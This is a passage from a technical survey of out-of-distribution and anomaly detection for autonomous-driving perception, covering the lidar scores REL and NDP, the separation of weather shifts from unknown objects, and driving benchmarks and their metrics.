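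If the armchair has positive logits of 4 for road, 1 for car and 0 for person, and corresponding negative logits of 5, 2 and 1, softmax over the positive logits still gives road 93.6%. But the exponentials of the negative logits sum to 158.5 and those of the positive logits to 58.3, so *r* = log(158.5/58.3) = 1, and the evidence favours "unknown". Adding a constant to all six logits leaves *r* unchanged but shifts the basic energy score.

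The training loss is log(1 + *eʳ*) for a known point and log(1 + *e*⁻ʳ) for an artificial outlier. At *r* = 1, the losses are 1.31 and 0.31. Engineers don't need to choose energy limits such as −12 and −6, but they do need to set a weight for the outliers, because known points vastly outnumber them. Li and colleagues use a weight of 100.

REL makes its outliers from road points. A procedure called Point Raise selects the road points within 25 to 75 cm of a random spot, pulls them towards the sensor to form a compact clump, and lifts each by a random height of 25 to 75 cm. REL reached a validation AP of 10.68% with these outliers, compared with 1.52% when trained on unlabelled objects instead.

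### Reweighting for rare classes

In 2026, Li and colleagues followed REL with the Neural Distribution Prior (NDP), which addresses class imbalance among the known points. Vegetation makes up more than a quarter of the points in SemanticKITTI, while people and bicycles each make up a tiny share. A network's predictions tend to be less confident for rare classes, so a fixed score can make a cyclist look like an unknown object.

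NDP multiplies its score by a learned weight *W*:

*s* = *W* log [(Σ_k exp(*f*⁺_k) + Σ_k exp(*f*⁻_k)) / Σ_k exp(*f*⁺_k)]

Without the weight, this equals log(1 + *eʳ*), where *r* is the REL score. This value rises with *r*, so the two scores rank points in the same order. The armchair's score changes from 1 to 1.31. The new score is always positive, which matters because multiplying a negative score by a large weight would make the point look more familiar.

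To compute *W*, NDP converts the point's logits into a vector of 16 numbers and uses an attention layer to compare it with a learned table of vectors, one per logit. A final layer turns the result into a weight of at least 1. Suppose two points both score 0.5 before weighting. The first has a pattern of logits that the network often produces for real bicycles, and the second has a pattern typical of the artificial obstacles. If NDP gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 3, their final scores are 0.5 and 1.5.

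Learning the weights works much better than calculating them from class frequencies. Using the basic energy score on the STU validation set, Li and colleagues measured an AP of 56.88% without reweighting, 23.87% with weights based on class frequencies and 66.54% with learned ones.

### Raising patches of road with Perlin noise

NDP also replaces Point Raise with a smoother way of deforming the road. It uses Perlin noise, a method from computer graphics for generating random hills and textures in which neighbouring points have similar values. The procedure, Perlin Raise, works as follows:

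1. Pick a random road point and collect every point within a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 metres.
2. Generate a Perlin noise pattern over this patch and keep the 30% of points with the highest values.
3. Rescale the values of those points to run from 0 to 1, and raise each point by 40 cm times its value.
4. Group the raised points into clusters and label the largest cluster as OOD.

A point with a rescaled value of 0.5 rises by 20 cm. In a patch with a one-metre radius, the raised part covers about 0.9 square metres before the last step. The shape changes every time, and training doesn't require a library of 3D models or a correction for point spacing. Li and colleagues weight each artificial outlier point 10,000 times as heavily as a known one.

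### Void regions as training outliers

Void regions are readily available as outliers, but in lidar scans they lack variety, consisting mostly of things such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. Chan and colleagues found the same lack of variety in the void regions of Cityscapes.

NDP therefore trains on void points with a separate loss called soft outlier exposure. If *q* is the network's estimated probability that a void point is an outlier, the loss is max(0, 0.9 − *q*). A void point with *q* = 0.7 adds 0.2 to the loss, and one with *q* = 0.95 adds nothing. Li and colleagues compared these training choices on the STU validation set.

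| Outliers used in training | Learned weight | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void regions only | Yes | 2.09 | 22.51 |
| Void regions and raised road, same loss | Yes | 11.03 | 8.28 |
| Raised road only | Yes | 67.10 | 1.92 |
| Raised road, void regions with soft loss | No | 58.69 | 3.02 |
| Raised road, void regions with soft loss | Yes | 74.24 | 1.43 |

Adding void regions to the raised road under the same loss cuts AP from 67.10% to 11.03%, while adding them with the soft loss raises it to 74.24%. AP is still 73.06% with a target of 1.0 instead of 0.9, so the lower target is not the main reason for the gain.

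The shape of the loss probably matters more. If a void point resembles a known class so closely that *q* is only 0.001, the ordinary loss, −log *q*, pushes its score up with a slope of 0.999. The soft loss has a slope of *q*(1 − *q*), or about 0.001, so under it the point has almost no influence on the network.

Soft outlier exposure trains the network to give high scores to bins and parking meters, so a vehicle might have to deal with alarms on these objects on every street. The STU benchmark cannot measure this problem because it leaves such objects unlabelled and ignores alarms on them.

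### High point scores but few whole objects

On the STU test set, NDP reaches an AP of 61.31% and an FPR95 of 3.30%. But its recall quality, the share of unknown objects it finds, is 25.58%, slightly below the maximum logit method's 26.14%.

To measure recall quality, the testers group flagged points into objects. A predicted object counts as correct if its IoU with a real one, measured in points, exceeds 50%. With *T* as the number of correct objects, *M* as missed ones and *F* as false ones, STU reports

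Recall quality = *T* / (*T* + *M*)

Recognition quality = *T* / (*T* + ½*F* + ½*M*)

Recall quality does not count false objects, but combining it with recognition quality gives their number. For every 100 real objects, NDP finds 25.58 and misses 74.42, so its recognition quality of 31.26% implies about 38 false objects. The same calculation gives about 2,300 for the maximum logit, whose recognition quality is 2.13%. The last two columns below come from this calculation.

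| Method | AP | FPR95 | Objects found per 100 | False objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.95 | 81.49 | 26 | 2,300 |
| Ensemble | 5.17 | 58.05 | 17 | 204 |
| REL | 10.17 | 21.69 | 34 | 450 |
| NDP | 61.31 | 3.30 | 26 | 38 |

NDP is far more usable than the maximum logit because it finds the same share of objects with about one-sixtieth as many false detections. It still misses three in four objects, which is not apparent from the point-level scores.

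Large, close objects dominate those scores. Suppose a scene contains a chair with 200 points and four bottles with 10 points each. A detector that marks the whole chair and none of the bottles catches 83% of the unknown points but only 20% of the objects.

The overlap rule is also hard to satisfy for small objects. If a detector marks eight of a bottle's ten points along with nine points of the surrounding road, the IoU is 8/19, or 42%, and the bottle counts as missed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that NDP's outlines are imprecise.

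At the threshold that gives an FPR95 of 3.30%, NDP flags about 3,300 of every 100,000 ordinary points, and many obstacles would merge with the false points around them. A higher threshold separates them better but loses the weaker detections. NDP found 50.50% of the objects on the validation sequences, about twice its share on the test set, so a builder should not rely on the validation figure.

### The tenfold improvement

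Li and colleagues describe NDP's test AP of 61.31% as more than ten times the previous best. That is correct relative to the ensemble's 5.17%, but REL, which largely the same team had released in November 2025, had already reached 10.17%. NDP's paper cites REL but leaves it out of the results tables. NDP's AP is six times REL's and about four times LIDO's 14.99%. NDP finds fewer whole objects than REL, 26 per 100 compared with 34, but makes far fewer false detections.

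Most of the sixfold gain seems to come from the training rather than from the learned weight. REL's validation AP was 10.68%. NDP without its learned weight ranks points by the same formula and reaches 58.69%, and the learned weight adds the remaining 15.6 points. For NDP's training, Li and colleagues changed the artificial obstacles, added void regions and increased the weight of the outliers from 100 to 10,000. They did not test these changes one at a time, so the share of the gain due to Perlin noise is unknown.

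Both papers also make a misleading comparison on SemanticKITTI, listing REL at 67.32% and NDP at 70.12% beside 44.68% for LiON and 20.08% for REAL. The LiON and REAL figures come from an older test in which the unknown class was "other vehicle", whereas REL and NDP were tested on miscellaneous structures and objects. The underlying networks also differ. On the newer test, the maximum logit alone reaches 53.86%, so NDP's advantage is much smaller than the table implies.

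### What raised road teaches the network

Perlin Raise produces low, irregular artificial obstacles on the road, which resemble most of the STU test objects in height and position, though not in detail. NDP may have learned to mark anything that interrupts a flat road as unknown. That rule is useful for debris, but it would also mark speed bumps and broken asphalt as unknown, and it would help little with an unfamiliar vehicle.

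The raised patches also differ from real objects. They slope up gradually from road level, while a bucket has steep sides. They keep the reflected intensity of asphalt and, as Li and colleagues note, cast no shadow, so a network could learn the same kind of shortcut as it could with the objects inserted into KITTI scans. A solid object 40 cm high, 10 metres from a lidar mounted 2 metres above the road, would hide the next 2.5 metres of road.

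The STU results show that the network learned more than these artefacts, because the test objects are real and cast shadows. NDP also flags armchairs, which are much taller than 40 cm. REL's result on SemanticKITTI is further evidence, since its only training outliers were raised patches of road, while SemanticKITTI's unknown classes are not limited to objects on the road. Compared with the maximum logit, REL raised AP from 53.86% to 67.32% and cut FPR95 from 47.63% to 18.66%.

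NDP's effect on ordinary road is less clear. On STU's validation sequence, panoptic quality averaged over the known classes hardly changed, at 52.37% compared with 52.73% for the standard network. But road quality fell from 71.46% to 40.37%, while terrain quality rose from 30.79% to 65.09%. This is a single sequence, and road quality on SemanticKITTI stayed at about 93%, so the drop may have little to do with the raised patches. The drop is still worth checking before anyone uses the network to find drivable road.

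A builder can test for a "bump in the road" rule by measuring false alarms on speed bumps, kerbs and potholes, and by checking whether the detector finds unknown objects off the road. Mosco and colleagues, who criticise STU for its simple scenes and few unknown objects, have built three more test sets that can be used for the second test. They inserted 3D models into scans from 32-, 40- and 64-beam lidars, removed the points that each object would hide and calculated its reflected intensity. One version of each set has objects only on the road, and another also has them on sidewalks and in parking areas. If NDP found objects on the road but missed similar ones on the sidewalk, its training on raised road would be the likely cause.

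## Separating unknown objects from changed weather, light and places

A perception network should keep labelling cars correctly when snow falls, which is a covariate shift, and its OOD detector should flag a mattress on the road, which is a semantic shift. Most OOD scores rise in both cases because they measure how much an input differs from the training data, and a training set of daytime city images contains neither snow nor mattresses.

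Training a network to detect unknown objects can make it worse at handling changed conditions, and vice versa. Gao, Li and colleagues compared differently trained versions of DeepLabv3+ on ACDC-POC, a set of 200 street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness with generated unknown objects added.

| Training | AP | FPR95 | Known-class mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.92 | 55.50 | 46.89 |
| Blurred, recoloured and otherwise distorted images | 2.09 | 72.79 | 48.60 |
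| PEBAL | 20.67 | 14.35 | 45.59 |
| RPL | 77.84 | 1.20 | 46.35 |

Distorting the training images raised mIoU but made unknown objects harder to detect. PEBAL, which uses outlier exposure, lowered mIoU but made them easier to detect. The differences in mIoU are small, but Li, Lu and colleagues found a similar conflict in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Outlier exposure improved its detection of most new classes but made it worse at recognising known classes in altered images.

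### Cases between the two kinds of shift

A snow-covered car is still a car, so the snow is a covariate shift. A detector should raise no alarm if the network labels the car correctly, but an alarm would be useful if the network labels it "terrain", even though the class is not new. Gao, Li and colleagues found that detectors often give high out-of-distribution scores to cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unusual clothes, even after training for changes in weather, because such training usually alters the whole image rather than individual objects.

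An overturned lorry also belongs to a known class, but the camera image may show its roof or underside. The label "truck" is enough to make the approaching vehicle brake. Motion-prediction software might still predict that the lorry will drive off, so an alarm has some value even when the label is right.

A new country can bring both kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. A double-decker bus still belongs to the Cityscapes bus class, but a sheep on a moorland road is an unknown object because Cityscapes has no class for it.

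Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, count an object as an anomaly only if it meets three conditions:

- It belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes.
- It is in the driving area or could move into it.
- It is large or heavy enough for a collision to affect the vehicle.

Under this rule, an alarm on the snow-covered car or the overturned lorry is a false alarm, whatever label the network gives the vehicle. Annotators can apply the rule without running a network.

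### Fog, blur and real bad weather

*ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) measured how changed conditions affect existing detectors by adding smog, colour changes and blur, each with a probability of 50%, to the 30 validation images of Fishyscapes Static.

| Detector | AP, original | AP, altered | FPR95, original | FPR95, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 19.09 | 10.52 | 23.99 | 100.0 |
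| Energy | 41.68 | 22.36 | 17.78 | 89.94 |
| Maximized Entropy | 72.91 | 52.31 | 13.57 | 100.0 |
| PEBAL | 92.08 | 57.02 | 1.52 | 97.17 |

PEBAL had to flag 1.5% of the ordinary pixels in the original images, and 97% in the altered ones, to catch 95% of the unknown pixels. Smog caused most of the increase. When Gao, Yan and He applied each change separately, this false-positive rate (FPR95) was 92% with smog, 6% with colour changes and 2% with blur. PEBAL's AUROC with smog was 48%, slightly worse than chance.

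Some of these alarms were justified, because the network's mIoU on the known classes also fell, from 87.5% to 58.8%. High scores across the whole image would be a reasonable sign that segmentation had deteriorated, but they would not help the vehicle find an obstacle.

Xia and colleagues tested detectors in real weather with ComsAmy, their benchmark of 468 photographs from the web. Of these, 250 show clear weather and 218 show rain, snow, fog, darkness, sandstorms and similar conditions. RPL's AP fell from 65.42% in clear weather to 49.67% in adverse weather, and its FPR95 rose from 43.60% to 61.42%. PEBAL's AP fell from 40.38% to 21.33%, and its FPR95 rose from 55.41% to 84.16%.

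The clear and adverse photographs show different objects and places, so weather may not explain the whole gap. Bad weather can also both hide an obstacle and make an ordinary road look strange, and AP does not separate these effects. Even in clear weather, RPL's FPR95 on ComsAmy is far above the 0.58% that a closely related version scored on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track. One likely reason is that ComsAmy includes deserts, forests and polar regions, which look very different from the scenes in Cityscapes.

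RPL and Mask2Anomaly performed best at night and in frost and fog, and worst in sandstorms, blizzards and rain. They were relatively robust to real fog, whereas PEBAL's performance collapsed in synthetic smog, so a builder can't assume that one detector's fog results apply to another.

Xia and colleagues reduce false alarms by adding softmax entropy to energy:

*s* = *H* + *E*

A road in unfamiliar light may produce small logits, which makes it look novel by energy alone. If the road logit still clearly exceeds the others, entropy stays low. If a foggy road pixel and an unknown object both have an energy of −6 but have entropies of 0 and 2, adding entropy to energy gives scores of −6 and −4, so the object ranks higher. Adding entropy barely raises the score of an armchair that the network confidently labels "road", since its entropy is also low.

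They also changed RPL's loss and trained RPL on unknown objects from an image generator, blended into the street images to match their lighting. Together, the changes raised RPL's AP on all of ComsAmy from 59.43% to 66.12% and cut FPR95 from 50.73% to 38.76%. The generated objects account for about two-thirds of the gain in AP.

### Why one score cannot identify the kind of shift

Suppose a network has only two features, one for brightness and one for shape, and the training data are centred on (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in each direction. A car at night lies at (4, 0) and an armchair in daylight at (0, 4). Both have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16, so no threshold on that distance can flag the armchair and ignore the car. Checking each feature separately would distinguish them.

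Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, for almost any single score, there are different OOD distributions that produce exactly the same distribution of scores. The proof does not show that this is true of snow and armchairs, for example, for a particular detector. In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the known data, several common scores separated known images well from OOD ones but gave heavily overlapping values to different kinds of OOD image.

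Their alternative, DISC, produces many numbers for each input. It adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model trained on known data, and compares the result with the original using several similarity measures at several noise levels. For driving images, Schmidt and colleagues also separate the two kinds of shift, using one detection branch for unfamiliar objects in part of an image and another for changes such as fog, rain and darkness.

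### ATTA's two levels

ATTA (anomaly-aware test-time adaptation) adjusts an existing detector to each new image. It first compensates for changed conditions and then looks for pixels that belong to unknown objects.

The compensation adjusts the mean and variance that the network's batch normalisation layers use:

1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the new image's activations at each of these layers.
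2. Measure how far they are from the training values, add up the differences over all layers, and convert the total into a probability *P* that the conditions have changed.
3. Replace the training mean with *P* *μ*_image + (1 − *P*) *μ*_train, and mix the variances in the same way.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between an activation's distribution in the image and in the training data. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation *σ*, it equals (*μ*_image − *μ*_train)² / (2*σ*²). Suppose an activation has a training mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A clear image with a mean of 2.1 adds 0.02 to the total, while a smoggy one with a mean of 3 adds 2.

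If *P* is 0.9 for the smoggy image, the layer uses a mean of 2.9. An activation of 3.2 is then 0.6 rather than 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so ordinary smoggy road looks less unusual. A small unknown object hardly affects the image's average, so it should still stand out.

To find unknown pixels, ATTA fits two normal curves to the image's OOD scores, one for known pixels and one for unknown pixels. With *a* as the score where the curves cross and *b* as the standard deviation of all the scores, the probability that a pixel is unknown is

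*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s* − *a*) / *b*))

With *a* = −8 and *b* = 2, scores of −10, −8.5 and −5 give probabilities of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.82. ATTA treats pixels below 0.3 as known and those above 0.6 as unknown, and ignores the rest. It then takes one training step that makes the network's predictions for both groups more confident, changing only the final classification block. It restores the original weights before the next image.

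On the altered Fishyscapes images, ATTA cut PEBAL's FPR95 from 97.17% to 2.94% and raised its mIoU from 58.8% to 85.6%. Gao, Yan and He chose ATTA's settings using those images, so the obstacle track is better evidence. On that track, ATTA raised PEBAL's AP from 5.0% to 76.5% and cut its FPR95 from 12.7% to 2.8%. This supports the explanation that snow, darkness and unfamiliar road surfaces caused most of PEBAL's failure there.

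The new normalisation, which compensates for changed conditions, contributes more than the extra training step. On Road Anomaly, PEBAL's AP rose from 45.10% to 55.81% with the normalisation alone, to 48.11% with the training step alone and to 59.05% with both.

The probability *P* matters because adapting to familiar conditions makes detection worse. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where the streets resemble those in Cityscapes, PEBAL's AP was 58.81%. Normalising every image with only its own statistics cut this to 35.01%, while ATTA raised it to 65.58%.

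ATTA has several limitations:

- It helps weak detectors less. With the energy score, AP on Road Anomaly rose only from 19.54% to 25.27%.
- Fitting two curves always produces an upper one, even if the road is empty. ATTA could then train the network to flag ordinary pixels. Road Anomaly cannot reveal this problem, because every photograph in it shows an unusual object.
- The compensation requires batch normalisation, which the Swin backbones used in many Mask2Former detectors lack.

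ATTA also slows the detector. On a Titan Xp, an older graphics card, the time to process a 2048-by-1024-pixel image rose from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 38 metres instead of 17. Peak memory rose from about 1.2 to 3.4 gigabytes. Since weather usually changes slowly, a vehicle could compute *P* once and reuse it, which reduces the time to 1.5 seconds. Engineers would still have to validate a network whose weights change with every frame.

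### Training on both shifts together

Gao, Li and colleagues address the problem before deployment. Their generated street scenes vary both the conditions and the unknown objects, so the network can learn to raise the OOD score only for the objects.

Their loss compares the scores of different pixels instead of holding them to fixed limits, as PEBAL does. For an unknown pixel with score *s*_u, an ordinary pixel from an original image with score *s*_o and an ordinary pixel from a generated scene with score *s*_g, two of its terms are

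max(0, 10 − (*s*_u − *s*_o)) + max(0, 5 − (*s*_u − *s*_g))

Suppose an armchair scores −4, a dry road −12 and the same road under snow −7. The armchair scores 8 above the dry road and 3 above the snowy one, so each term adds a penalty of 2. Training would widen both gaps. A further term grows when the snowy road scores higher than the dry one, so training also pulls ordinary pixels in changed conditions back towards their usual scores.

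Gao, Li and colleagues train in two stages. They first freeze the segmentation network and train only a new layer that computes the OOD score, initialized with a copy of the classifier's weights. They then train the network's features as well, using the new loss together with the usual segmentation loss. They found that training everything at once worked less well, because an untrained OOD score can disrupt the features.

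On ACDC-POC, this method reached an AP of 82.41%, an FPR95 of 1.01% and an mIoU of 54.12%. RPL was close on the first two measures, so the main gain was eight points of mIoU. Night remained difficult, with an mIoU of only 35.4%, compared with 24.4% for RPL. Unknown objects were also harder to detect on MUAD, a simulated dataset that changes the appearance of individual objects as well as the weather. The method's AP there was 36.08%, compared with 27.70% for RPL.

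Generative models produced the unknown objects in both the training images and ACDC-POC, which may inflate the method's scores on ACDC-POC. With the same type of network, the method also outperformed ATTA with PEBAL on real objects, reaching an AP of 74.60% against 59.05% on Road Anomaly and 90.71% against 76.5% on the obstacle track. The two systems differ in their outlier training as well as in how they handle changed conditions, so the comparison doesn't show which approach to changed weather is better.

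Almost all of the extra computation happens before deployment. The team generated about as many images as the Cityscapes training set contains, filtered them, and trained on one or two A40 GPUs. At run time, the network needs only one extra layer, so it should be nearly as fast as before. But the image generator tends to fail on distant scenes and small objects, so this training may help least with distant obstacles.

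### Removing alarms that lie flat on the road

Depth can also help remove false alarms, because a wet patch or a shadow lies flush with the road, while most obstacles stick out. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) groups flagged pixels into regions, discards very small ones and those at the image border, and estimates depth from the single camera image. It then removes regions level with the surrounding road and keeps those that rise above or drop below it.

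This method requires no training and does not depend on recognising the weather. But it needs a depth estimate, which may be poor in fog or darkness, and it could filter out a real hazard that lies flat, such as a sheet of metal.

The method also enlarges the road mask slightly to suppress thin false alarms along kerbs and guardrails. Enlarging it too much can hide small obstacles near the edge of the road.

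### Monitors that flag both shifts on purpose

Some researchers want an alarm when conditions change. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) argues that covariate shift can make a network fail without warning and can also indicate a faulty sensor. The paper's detector, CovariateFlow, splits an image into a blurred version and the fine detail that blurring removes. A normalizing flow learns which detail usually accompanies which blurred content. Sensor noise changes the detail but leaves the blurred content much the same, so the combination is improbable under the flow. The paper tests the detector on general photographs with artificial corruptions.

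*A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* also treats changed weather as something to flag. Its OOD images come from three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks, which deliberately alter an image to mislead a network. Distance-based detectors did best overall. A detector that ignored weather, as ATTA is meant to, would do badly on the weather images, so a builder has to check whether a benchmark rewards flagging the same changes they want flagged.

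*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) scores whole images with large pretrained encoders. The monitor represents each Cityscapes training image as one feature vector and fits a density model to these vectors. It doesn't use the driving network's outputs, so it also works with a supplier's closed perception module.

The best version overall uses Grounding DINO's image encoder and a normalizing flow. The table gives the share of changed images that this version accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

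| Test images | Accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Lost and Found, with real obstacles | 16% |
| Cityscapes with generated objects | 2% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Real snow | 4% |
| Indian streets | 0% |

An alarm from this monitor does not show whether an obstacle, snow or a new country caused it, or where in the image the cause is. Other whole-image scores do not respond equally to unknown objects and changed conditions. GradNorm, which uses the segmentation network's gradients, had an AUROC of 98% for dense fog but 45% for generated objects.

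The monitor's success with generated objects may also come partly from traces that the image generator leaves behind.

### When an alarm about the weather is useful

An alarm about rain is useful only if rain makes the network perform worse, for example by missing pedestrians. Keser and colleagues tested whether their monitor identifies the images that are segmented less accurately. They ran DeepLabv3+, trained on Cityscapes, on images of Indian streets and kept only those that the monitor ranked as most familiar.

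| Images kept | Known-class mIoU |
|---|---|
| All | 43.58% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38% |

The ranking therefore gives some information about accuracy, but discarding three-quarters of the images improved accuracy by less than six points. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, the monitor would reject almost every image of an Indian street. A constant alarm may be justified when mIoU is only 44%, but it cannot help the vehicle distinguish easier streets from harder ones.

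The right response also depends on the network. ATTA restored most of the accuracy lost on the altered Fishyscapes images, so an alarm about them would be useful for the unadapted network but mostly unnecessary for the adapted one. Keser and colleagues' monitor scores only the image, so it would raise the same alarm for both. A builder using such a monitor would need to measure the driving network's accuracy in each condition, and again after retraining.

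A system can also report changed conditions and unknown objects separately, with one score for the whole image and another for each pixel. ATTA already computes both, but Gao, Yan and He use the image-level probability only to adjust the network.

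## Testing a detector on driving data

The test set determines whether an alarm counts as correct. Designers of camera benchmarks get their unknown objects by placing real objects on a road, pasting objects into street images, collecting unusual photographs from the web, or searching ordinary driving recordings.

| Benchmark | Source of unknown objects | Test images | Kinds of object | AP of random scores |
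|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Staged | 1,043 | 7 | 0.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Staged | 275 | – | 0.3% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track | Staged | 327 | 31 | 0.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | 1,000 | 12 | 2.5% |
| Road Anomaly | Web | 60 | – | – |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track | Web | 100 | 26 | 14% |
| CODA | Driving recordings | 1,500 | Over 30 | – |

Random scores get an AP equal to the share of scored pixels that are unknown, so AP values from different benchmarks are not comparable. Plain softmax has an AP of 28.0% on the anomaly track, which is twice the random AP, and 15.7% on the obstacle track, which is about 50 times the random AP.

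### Staged objects

LostAndFound shows small objects on German streets, filmed in clear weather with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes, so it tests whether a detector finds small obstacles when little else has changed. The original version counts children and bicycles as unknown, although Cityscapes contains both. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) removed the images containing them to make the NoKnown version in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. Its 1,043 images come from only 12 scenes, and many are nearly identical video frames.

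The original Lost and Found labels cover only the objects and the road, so they cannot be used to measure false alarms on buildings. Blum and colleagues relabelled part of the dataset to make Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where detectors are scored on the background too.

For the obstacle track, Chan, Lis and colleagues photographed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Switzerland and Germany. The surfaces include gravel, brick and cracked asphalt, and none of the methods they tested did well on every surface. Shoeb and colleagues point out, however, that safety rules keep staged scenes simple, with little traffic and few hidden or moving objects.

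### Pasted objects

Blum and colleagues made Fishyscapes Static by cutting objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes out of PASCAL VOC photographs and pasting them into Cityscapes images. Pasting gives exact outlines and can put an unknown object almost anywhere in the scene. But PEBAL scores very differently on pasted and real objects, which suggests that a detector may respond to the pasting. All 12 object classes also appear in COCO, so a detector's training on COCO outliers may have included the same kinds of object.

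Blum and colleagues also made Fishyscapes Web, for which they planned to paste in new objects from the web every three months. In June 2019 they improved the blending, adding blur and glow effects. The AP of one version of Embedding Density fell from 78.9% on the March images to 41.9% on the June ones. A network with an extra output trained on void regions rose from 52.9% to 56.8%, replacing it in first place. Blum and colleagues cite Embedding Density's drop as evidence that it is sensitive to visual appearance, though the objects had also changed.

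### Web photographs

The anomaly track extends Road Anomaly with 68 new photographs and more detailed labels. Each of its 100 images shows a different scene, and unknown objects fill between 0.5% and 40% of the image. This variety makes it a good test of whether a detector works across many kinds of objects and places, but a low score is harder to interpret because the scenery may be as unfamiliar as the object. Shoeb and colleagues left Road Anomaly out of their comparison because its camera positions differ so much from those in Cityscapes.

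The anomaly track counts an object as unknown if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. It excludes background mountains, water and street lights from scoring, so PixOOD's alarms on mountains would not affect its score there. The obstacle track counts anything on the road that blocks the way as an obstacle, whatever its class. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fallen tree, which belongs to the known class "vegetation" but is in a dangerous place. The tree would count as an obstacle but not as an anomaly.

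### Objects from driving recordings

*CODA* (2022) contains 1,500 real driving scenes with an average of four unusual objects each. Most scenes come from ONCE, a large driving dataset, and the rest from KITTI and nuScenes. Nobody placed the objects for the test, so they appear in natural positions and traffic. Ordinary object detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8% on CODA. Mean average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over classes and overlap requirements.

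Nekrasov and colleagues warn that some of CODA's objects, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in the training data. CODA therefore tests whether a detector finds rare objects, not necessarily unfamiliar ones. It labels objects with boxes, so it cannot measure how well a method outlines an obstacle.

Holding classes out of an existing dataset causes a similar problem. The three classes held out in BDD-Anomaly are all Cityscapes classes, so results on it are meaningful only for a network trained without those classes.

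### Why a 1% false-positive rate is too high

A 2048-by-1024-pixel image has about 2.1 million pixels. Suppose that it contains an obstacle of 1,000 pixels, and that a detector catches 95% of the obstacle while flagging 1% of the other pixels. It then marks 950 obstacle pixels and about 21,000 ordinary ones. Its precision is

950 / (950 + 20,962) = 4.3%

More than 95% of the marked pixels are false alarms, even though the FPR95 is only 1%. The problem is even harder to see from the AUROC. The detector finds at least 95% of the obstacle's pixels at every false-positive rate from 1% to 100%, so its AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%.

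To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the detector could flag only 950 ordinary pixels, a false-positive rate of 0.045%. Blum and colleagues therefore rank methods by AP, and they also report FPR95.

### Counting obstacles instead of pixels

Obstacles on the obstacle track range in size from 18 to 77,435 pixels, so in pixel-level metrics the largest counts as much as about 4,300 of the smallest. Component-level metrics group connected pixels with the same label into components and give every obstacle equal weight.

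Chan, Lis and colleagues measure how well the predictions cover a true component *k* with an adjusted IoU:

sIoU(*k*) = |*k* ∩ *P*| / |(*k* ∪ *P*) \ *A*|

*P* is the set of pixels in all predicted regions that touch *k*, and *A* contains the pixels of all other true components. Suppose two crates of 100 pixels each have 20 pixels of road between them, and a detector marks both crates and the gap as one region of 220 pixels. The ordinary IoU for each crate is 100/220, or 45%. The adjusted version leaves out the other crate's pixels and gives 100/120, or 83%. Merging the crates hardly matters, because a vehicle has to avoid both.

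The positive predictive value (PPV) of a predicted region is the share of its pixels that lie on true obstacles. At a cut-off τ, a true component counts as found if its sIoU exceeds τ, and a predicted region counts as false if its PPV is τ or less. The F1 score combines the numbers of found components, missed components and false regions with the same formula as STU's recognition quality.

On the obstacle track, with τ at 0.5, Maximized Entropy finds 211 of the 388 obstacles, misses 177 and marks 158 false regions. Its F1 is 211 / (211 + ½ × 158 + ½ × 177), or 55.7%. Mean F1 is the average F1 over 11 values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

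Touching objects still count as one component, so a detector gets no extra credit for finding every sheep in a packed flock. *OoDIS* (2024) adds an outline and a box for each object in the anomaly track, so testers can count the objects individually.

The leading methods rank in a different order on component metrics than on AP. The table shows the six methods with the highest AP on the obstacle track, out of the 25 entries that Shoeb and colleagues compare. LR applies UEM's likelihood-ratio idea to features from Segment Anything.

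| Method | AP | Rank by AP | Mean F1 | Rank by mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, with proxy outliers | 95.12 | 1 | 57.44 | 5 |
| UEM | 94.38 | 2 | 43.30 | 13 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.22 | 3 | 68.15 | 4 |
| UNO | 93.19 | 4 | 77.65 | 2 |
| EAM | 92.87 | 5 | 75.58 | 3 |
| LR | 92.00 | 6 | 78.40 | 1 |

RbA's AP is about three points higher than UNO's, but its mean F1 is 35 points lower. UNO covers obstacles more completely, with an average sIoU of 71% compared with 53% for RbA. Its predicted regions also contain less ordinary road, with an average PPV of 72% compared with 59%. UNO's output would probably be more useful to a planner that has to steer around separate obstacles.

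A method's rank can vary even among the component metrics. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that its method, ContMAV, ranked first on SegmentMeIfYouCan for FPR95, PPV and mean F1, but fourth for AP and sixth for sIoU.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

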